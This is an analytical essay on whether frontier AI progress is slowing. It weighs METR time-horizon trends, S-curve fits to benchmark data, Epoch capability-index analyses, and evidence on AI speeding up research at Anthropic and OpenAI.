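In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and compute, Ord expected only "a bit of slowdown" that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase the compute for reasoning training about tenfold before it matched the amount used for pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Beyond that point, he argues, gains become much more expensive. He added that new ideas could revive scaling, and that time horizons might keep rising in the meantime, partly because developers were spending more on inference, a cost that time-horizon benchmarks may not measure.

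*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives a similar account. Time horizons had doubled every seven months before 2024 and roughly every 3.5 months since, which is about tenfold growth a year. The author's best guess was that growth would slow to the older rate in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training took up a sizeable share of developers' compute.

That share matters because developers can multiply the compute used for reasoning training without greatly increasing the total only while the share is small. If reasoning training uses 5% of a developer's training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 45%. If it uses half, the same step raises the total to 5.5 times its original size.

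If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, that would be a bend on METR's measure, but the earlier gains would remain. Two years at the faster pace produce time horizons about ten times longer than two years at the slower pace, a gain equivalent to about two extra years of progress at the slower pace.

The same post describes a later and broader slowdown. After 2030, continuing to increase compute at the present pace would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI had not arrived by then, growth in compute would slow sharply, and many years of smaller gains in chip and model efficiency would follow.

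Progress could even look fastest shortly before such a slowdown. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which scored above the trend in spring 2026 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos seemed to cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. Todd argued that if Anthropic had made an unusually large jump in training compute, it had brought forward gains that would otherwise have come later, and it could not keep increasing compute at that rate.

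The weakness of this view is that its supporters can keep postponing the slowdown. In 2025, Todd hedged between the faster trend and a return to the older one, and he acknowledged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that this made his forecasts too slow. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. People who predict a slowdown every year risk repeating the UN's mistake with birth rates. Ord's version has not yet failed in this way, because he expected little slowing before 2027.

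A different challenge is that AI may speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo, expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. They thought progress would then slow too, before any help from AI that does AI research.

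By November the group expected that help to be very large. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

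### Predictions for 2027

The table translates each view into a prediction for 2027. The growth figures follow from doubling times of 3.5 and seven months.

| View | Progress in 2027 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has begun to flatten | Slower than in recent years, with gains concentrated in particular tasks | Inputs are expensive and returns are shrinking |
| No bend yet, steady trend | Time horizons grow about tenfold over the year | Scaling still works, and new methods replace old ones |
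| No bend yet, growing acceleration | Faster than the trend since 2024, with AI able to replace human AI researchers | AI does more of the research |
| Bend in about 2027 | Time horizons grow about 3.3-fold over the year | Reasoning training is no longer cheap to increase |
| Bend in about 2030 | Much the same as the steady trend | Spending can keep growing for a few more years |

Events in 2027 may not distinguish between all of these views. A trend that ends in 2030 and one that continues past it will look the same until then. The difference between tenfold and 3.3-fold growth is hard to see in a single model, because METR's uncertainty intervals for the most capable models are so wide. Developers could also choose to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's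 chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown. If developers did slow down, a year of slow progress would reveal little about the limits of their methods.

The two views also disagree about what the capability data already show. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that finding but concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could also show a single jump at Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) A single jump would fit Todd's explanation of a large one-off increase in compute, while a lasting rise in the rate would favour the forecasters who expect AI to speed up research. Neither fits a slowdown that has already begun, unless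 benchmarks misrepresent real work as badly as Naam believes.

Nearly everyone agrees that compute costs are rising steeply, but they disagree about when developers will no longer be able to pay. This should be the easiest point to check, because companies announce their spending and start building data centres well before the resulting models appear.

People who believe in successive S-curves give less weight to disappointing products. They can read a weak flagship model as a sign that one method is ending and another will soon take over, and GPT-4.5 fits that description fairly well. Later AGI dates may similarly reflect forecasters' errors rather than a change in the pace of AI, since Todd found that most forecasts from the previous 18 months had underestimated the pace of progress.

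Forecasts of earlier dates need the same caution. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues all thought it likely in 2027, and their largest single reason was METR's report on one company.

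## Curves fitted to METR's time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and dated its inflection point to 6 June 2025. Alexander counts this Wharton curve among premature forecasts of a plateau. If they were right, AI progress had passed its steepest point eight months before they released the paper in February 2026.

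New models soon exceeded the curve's ceiling. But the paper also treats AI progress as the product of two S-curves, and that idea has held up better than the numbers the paper gave for it.

### The fit of February 2026

Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. To the 50% time horizons of these models they fitted

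h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2)

where h is the time horizon, d the release date, σ the standard logistic function and γ the ceiling. The parameters δ1 and δ2 set the speed of the rise and the date of the inflection point. Ge and colleagues chose all three parameters to minimise the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the curve and the data.

That error was 27.4 for the S-curve and 339.9 for METR's exponential. The units are squared minutes, so the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

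Ge and colleagues warn against reading this as a clear win for the S-curve. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, while they fitted theirs to the horizon itself, and a curve tuned to one kind of error will usually have a lower error of that kind than a curve tuned to another. The S-curve also has three parameters to the exponential's two, which gives it more flexibility to fit the data. Both errors were measured on the AI models used to fit the curves, with no test on later ones. Ge and colleagues call their work "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal" and consider continued exponential growth plausible.

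Of these problems, the use of raw minutes probably matters most. In METR's data, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A curve that puts GPT-4 at twice its measured value adds 29 to the sum of squared errors, while being only 10% off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max adds about 300. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and a curve could overstate it a hundredfold while adding only 11. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determine where the S-curve bends, and models from the previous six years have little effect.

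Those recent models also have the least certain horizons. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that passes within 5 minutes of the published values is fitting a lot of noise. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold error counts the same for every model, which suits a dispute about growth rates.

### The ceiling it implies

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here 6 June 2025, so the ceiling is twice the curve's height on that date. On METR's original task suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. If the curve's height in early June was 100 minutes, the ceiling is about 3 hours 20 minutes. On METR's enlarged suite, o3 reached 121 minutes, which would raise the ceiling to about 4 hours.

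METR had already published a higher value, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its tracker on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the Wharton paper. That result alone did not refute the curve, because its interval started at 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, added on 20 February 2026, was much stronger evidence against the curve. After a correction in March, its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval that started at 5 hours. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

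The figure for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives several alternatives:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Same slope for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
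| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task lengths | 5 h 9 min to 5 h 36 min, depending on the curve |

Even the lowest figure is above 4 hours. The ceiling was wrong, and it had lasted less than a month.

Ge and colleagues themselves said that researchers should compare the rival forecasts as new data arrived. Their conclusion also allowed for linear growth, so it should be tested the same way. A straight line from o1, at 39 minutes in December 2024, through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reaches only about 3 hours 20 minutes by early February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

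METR's long-run trend did no better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025. Doubling every 207 days from there gives a little over 3 hours for Opus 4.6, while doubling every 89 days, the pace METR had measured since 2024, gives about 15 hours, much closer to the published 12. But starting from Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier, the slow trend gives about 7 hours and the fast one about 9, and both lie inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The result for Opus 4.6 is enough to rule out a four-hour ceiling but not to establish how fast the horizon was growing.

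### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

The more elaborate model in the Wharton paper splits AI capability into two parts:

h = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

Here b is base ability, which comes from pretraining and other non-reasoning training, and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for a model without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful. In their account, base ability grew exponentially while developers used more data and larger models, then began to level off when this became too expensive, but reasoning training arrived in time to keep total capability rising.

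They tried three shapes for b and r and estimated the parameters from success and failure on individual tasks. Two S-curves gave a mean squared error of 203.7. Splines, which are flexible curves made of polynomial pieces, gave 511.8, and two exponentials gave 2,874.7. With S-curves, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

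Both dates rest on little data. Of the 15 models, the newest that certainly lacks reasoning training is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the supposed turn in base ability. After that, the researchers had to infer base ability mostly from models that also reason. At most seven of the 15 are reasoning models, and the newest came out more than six months before the predicted turn in the reasoning curve. As Sandberg and colleagues showed, points from the early part of an S-curve barely constrain its later part.

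The numerical forecast was also far too low for Opus 4.6, because it follows METR's long-run trend until July 2026. That trend reaches roughly 5 hours in June 2026. Both S-curves would by then be at least halfway up, so their product could rise less than fourfold from there, to under 20 hours. A ceiling near 10 hours is more likely, because base ability would have been levelling off for 18 months. Mythos Preview was probably above 10 hours before the predicted plateau began.

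The paper's theorem, which does not depend on these estimates, concerns the product of any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the earliest inflection point, the product grows exponentially. As each curve flattens, the product keeps growing, but its growth rate falls. Once the last curve has passed its inflection point, the product can double at most twice before reaching its ceiling.

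Suppose three such curves contribute equally to growth, and their product doubles every 4 months at the start. When one has flattened, two thirds of the growth rate remains and the product doubles about every 6 months. When two have flattened, it doubles every 12 months. When all three have flattened, growth stops. A straight line on a logarithmic chart could easily fit a few noisy measurements from much of this period, but it would not predict the stop.

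However, under the theorem's assumptions, the growth rate can only fall, because every logistic curve's proportional growth declines from the start. METR's data show growth speeding up after 2024, which the fitted model can reproduce because of the 1 in the bracket. While reasoning ability is tiny compared with that 1, it adds almost nothing to growth, but its contribution increases as reasoning ability approaches 1. A new technology can therefore speed up total growth for a while, a case the theorem does not cover.

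The argument still shows that a straight line on METR's chart may be the sum of several finite improvements, and that anyone who extends it is assuming more will follow. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade and may continue. They also acknowledge that base and reasoning ability could be divided further, into data, algorithms, model design and so on. We don't know how many S-curves are involved or which will be the last, so we can't use the theorem to predict when progress will plateau.

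### METR's exponential and its doubling times

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues measured horizons from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Their exponential trend explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, depending on the data and method.

In an appendix, METR reports that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. It decided against curves with more parameters because, with only 11 frontier models and a simple curve already fitting so well, they would be more likely to match noise than to predict well. Since the trend showed no signs of levelling off, METR wrote, it was "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

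Ge and colleagues describe METR as having fitted a logistic curve with an inflection point far in the future, but that claim does not appear in the appendix. The two groups agree that the data cannot rule out a plateau, but they disagree about which curve to assume for now. METR's choice is simpler, but the Wharton model includes an explanation for why growth might stop.

METR recalculated the trend in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports results for both the original suite and the enlarged one.

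| Models released | Tasks | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original suite, as published by Kwa and colleagues | 207 days (166 to 240) |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Enlarged suite, with old values for models before 2023 | 196 days |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Original suite | 165 days (129 to 211) |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Enlarged suite | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 to late 2025 | Original suite | 109 days |
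| 2024 to late 2025 | Enlarged suite | 89 days |

Fits that start at later dates give shorter doubling times. On a single S-curve, doubling times would lengthen as the ceiling approached, so this is fairly good evidence against a bend in the 50% horizon before the end of 2025.

The exact pace is less certain. For models released since 2023, the new tasks cut the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days, although the models tested were mostly the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Kwa and colleagues had trusted the slope more than any single horizon, reasoning that an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. The new tasks instead shifted the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions, which steepened the line. The figures since 2024 are also based on few models.

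METR's correction in March 2026 matters less. Its fitting procedure had made every success curve slightly too shallow, and fixing this cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the pace since 2024.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 AI models. They found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, their curve is close to straight.

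To test their method, they fitted it to four fifths of the task families, predicted the results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every family. It was more accurate than the straight-line version on all twelve measures they used. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 generation. The two methods give almost the same success curves for the strongest models, so the correction changes the estimates for models from 2023 and 2024 more than those for today's strongest models.

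Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Neither they nor METR use release dates when estimating horizons, so the straight line on METR's chart is not a product of the method. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, with a squared correlation of 0.996.

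The flat stretch therefore probably does not explain the faster doubling since 2024, even though several models crossed it at around that time.

The shape of the curve relating task difficulty to length is unknown beyond about 30 hours. A steep stretch there would make steady progress look like a slowdown, and a second flat stretch could hide a real slowdown. Researchers who find a bend in the time-horizon trend at longer task lengths will need to check how difficulty changes with length there before they attribute the bend to the AI models.

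### The 50% bar and the tidiness of the tasks

Gary Marcus has objected that METR's main measure requires success only half the time. This is a reasonable concern about what the horizon implies for practical work, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to notice. But it bears on the S-curve question only if a stricter success threshold gives a different trend, which it did not in Kwa and colleagues' data.

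As with GPT-5, models usually either succeed on every attempt at a given task or fail on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that this was true of 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if repeated attempts were independent.

The 80% horizons show one possible sign of a bend. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that they had risen quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier, slower slope. The commenter attributed this to the growing share of compute that goes to reasoning training. Other commenters suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons.

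METR's later analysis suggests that the gap comes partly from the fitting method. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic formula gives such failures almost zero probability for a strong model, so the fitted curve becomes shallower to accommodate them, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR counted every run by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The slowdown in 80% horizons may still be real, but these data are too weak to establish it.

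Nathan Witkin objected in *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026) that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR largely agrees. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, limited resources or unclear scoring. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. At a given task length, each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

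METR's researchers reply that they found no plateau specific to messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and tidier tasks. Their method gave an even shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, about 70 days. That figure is probably too short, because the benchmark's annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take. Four problems that the annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes took METR's testers between 8 and 84 minutes.

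Making a task messier can hurt people more than AI. In one experiment, METR gave the files in a search task meaningless names and described the target less precisely. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the file was called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase in the instructions, found nothing and guessed. With vaguer instructions, it searched more broadly.

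If unrealistic tasks inflate every horizon by the same factor, they raise the trend line without changing its slope. Starting from o1, Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving all horizons would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by about seven months, while halving the speed of progress would delay it by almost five years. So Witkin's objection would undermine the evidence against a bend only if progress were also slower on real work. METR's messier tasks are not messy enough to rule that out, and Naam's data from inside OpenAI suggest it may be true.

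### A test near its ceiling

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". When METR added the result for Mythos Preview in May, it also added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. METR has times from successful human attempts for five of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. By its own analysis, about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. Estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high than too low, because an overestimate can place a task among the longest. This probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

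A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon considerably. Opus 4.5 never succeeded at one public machine-learning task and succeeded at another in a quarter of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded at both every time. Results like these are the main reason removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

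By a rough calculation, the suite is poor at distinguishing horizons above 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which together with its 50% horizon fixes the slope of its success curve. With the same slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, one with a 32-hour horizon at 60%, and one with a 64-hour horizon at 70%. With 31 tasks, the standard error of such a success rate is about 9 percentage points, so a doubling of the horizon would be hard to tell from chance. Comparing models on the same tasks removes some of this error, but if a model solves nearly all of them, the results give only a lower bound on its horizon.

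A test at its ceiling can therefore neither confirm nor exclude a bend. If METR had kept using the same suite, estimates between 16 and 20 hours could have looked like a plateau while the true horizon kept doubling every four months. A single estimate of 60 hours could also have come from success on a few unusual tasks while growth was slowing. The estimate for Mythos Preview is high enough to refute a ceiling of 4 hours, but determining whether growth changed after the spring of 2026 requires longer tasks, such as those METR added in November, and other measures.

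## Whether the pace has changed since late 2025

The public record of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows steady or slightly faster progress since late 2025. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. However, figures from OpenAI and Google on real research work show that their agents are far less reliable than benchmark trends suggest. By a strict standard of success, those agents seem to have improved slowly.

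### The public record

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a math index it built from several benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line, which means constant progress, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a finite date. Another used two straight lines, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it.

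None of the eight options was an S-curve. Only the two made of separate straight segments could have shown a slowdown, if the later segment had been flatter. The study therefore mainly compared steady progress with accelerating progress.

A flexible curve usually fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted results it had held back. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on models from the following six months. It then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated the test until no models remained.

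On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the pair of lines predicted best, ahead of the single straight line. In that fit, reasoning models start from a higher level and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The broad result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, including spreading each gain evenly over the days between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

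The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in recent training. Epoch AI's other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers have aimed much of their training at such problems. The acceleration may be limited to work of that kind. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace on it would be hard to detect.

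The acceleration in this study began with the reasoning models of 2024. That is good evidence against a slowdown in 2024 or most of 2025, but Epoch AI had only a few months of results from after October 2025. The best scores on its index since then cover more of that later period.

| Period | Best ECI score | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) to 5 February 2026 | 150.0 to 155.9 | about 12 points a year |
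| 5 February 2026 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 155.9 to 167 | about 19 points a year |
| Whole period | 150.0 to 167 | about 16 points a year |

Epoch AI puts the average pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. An analyst who compared the latest six months with that average could have reported a slowdown in February 2026 and an acceleration that September.

Neither announcement would have been reliable. If the February score had been 2 points higher, the rate would have been about 16 points a year in both periods. Epoch AI also estimates all the scores together, so new results can change old scores in later editions of the index. The record rises in steps as companies release models, so short-term rates are sensitive to the choice of dates. This year, the best score rose by about 6 points between early February and the release of GPT-5.5 Pro in April, then by about 5 over the next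 four to five months.

According to an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. This is close to the 16 in the table and 17% above Epoch AI's average over a longer period. The 17% gap could easily be noise, because the two averages cover overlapping periods and come from different versions of the index.

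Sceptics pointed to the ECI in the spring, when time horizons seemed to be rising sharply. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited a graph by Naam showing Claude Mythos Preview close to the index's trend. He also attributed much of the recent improvement to added tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, rather than to larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

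The public data show no slowdown since late 2025, and only weak evidence of a further acceleration after the one in 2024.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The stronger evidence for a further acceleration comes from non-public data. METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents.

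Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes models it has not released. METR used AECI scores to estimate a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

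METR's overall judgement rests on more than this index and is less precise. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its researchers disagreed somewhat.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October. Zvi notes that including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the technical document that accompanies a model). Scores kept rising quickly through all three models, which also makes a single jump at Mythos a less likely explanation.

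METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is its most relevant finding for the bear case, which predicts that capability gains will slow as compute becomes harder to add. If METR is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its rate of progress without growing its training compute any faster, so the difference must have come from better methods or other inputs. The finding also weakens Todd's suggestion that an unusually large jump in compute for Mythos brought later gains forward, at least as an explanation of the whole year's progress.

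A doubling of the pace also surprised METR. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explains that diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would normally rule out a doubling unless some other input grew remarkably. METR believes this input is work done by AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, an 80% share implies about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

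METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This fits what outsiders could see at the time. Todd calculated in the spring that AI made researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. Anthropic had asked 18 of its researchers about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

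METR also looked for bottlenecks, and it saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. The bear case relies on limits to compute and data. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has limited confidence in its current view. The finding also covers only one year at one well-funded company, so it is compatible with a slowdown in 2028.

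### How much the public can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable if the details are as valuable as he believes, but the redactions prevent outsiders from testing the conclusions about compute or bottlenecks.

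There are still reasons to trust METR. It accepted no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the company's models, and it has publicly disagreed with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research risks, partly because of a small and poorly framed staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

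According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in its private report was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

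The larger uncertainty is in the index itself. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the 95% interval. A value of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between Anthropic's 1.9 and the industry's 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had been gaining 10 points a year while the industry gained 14, and that Anthropic now gains 19. Its rate would have risen 1.9-fold, but much of that would be recovery from a slow start, and its present pace would be only about a third above the industry's old one. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, its scores may be the better guide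 to real ability, and the industry's lower figure would partly reflect rivals' scores that had been inflated all along.

METR lists possible sources of error, including Anthropic's unusually slow growth from 2023 to 2025, AECI's emphasis on tasks with checkable answers, and causes of progress other than AI. There could also be errors in the other direction, because some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen further and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical impact.

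### How much AI helps researchers

METR's estimate would be more convincing if researchers' productivity had risen enough to produce it. Anthropic's staff think it has. In informal polls, those using its best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Staff had reported half that for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

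A twelvefold gain in individual productivity can speed up research by much less than twelvefold. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at the steps that used to take up half of a research project's duration, but doesn't shorten the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run. The total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of what it was, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI reduced the time for those steps to zero, research would go only twice as fast.

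People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR's earlier research had shown. OpenAI asked a better question when it surveyed 101 of its research staff about what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer, according to the ixbt article, was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing resources. If a team of 60 people with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The two surveys are not directly comparable because the companies and models differ, but asking about trade-offs produced a much smaller estimate than asking directly about productivity.

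Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original study of time horizons, tried to estimate from code output how much coding agents had raised researchers' productivity. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line of code was as useful as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is the weak point, since AI systems can easily produce more lines than a task needs.

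These results make a large speed-up believable, but they don't independently confirm a doubling of progress. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), said that overall progress would probably not keep up with growth in measures such as code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published a second report in the series, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. It estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

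Naam bases his case for slow progress in real work on data of this kind. In a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he interpreted OpenAI's figures on real research tasks as flat. In November he compared OpenAI's slowly growing 80% horizon with figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model.

His central comparison is between 80% horizons. Converting the best ECI score of 1 September into a METR time horizon gives 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177 times Google's. The real figures are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

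A rough calculation shows how this can be consistent with a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours, though the two seem to conflict. The calculation places OpenAI's two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draws METR's logistic success curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
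| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. OpenAI's agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the success curve became shallower and the point where it reaches 80% hardly moved. The 80% values are extrapolations to tasks about ten times shorter than any in the data, so the exact minutes are unreliable, though they are close to Naam's estimate.

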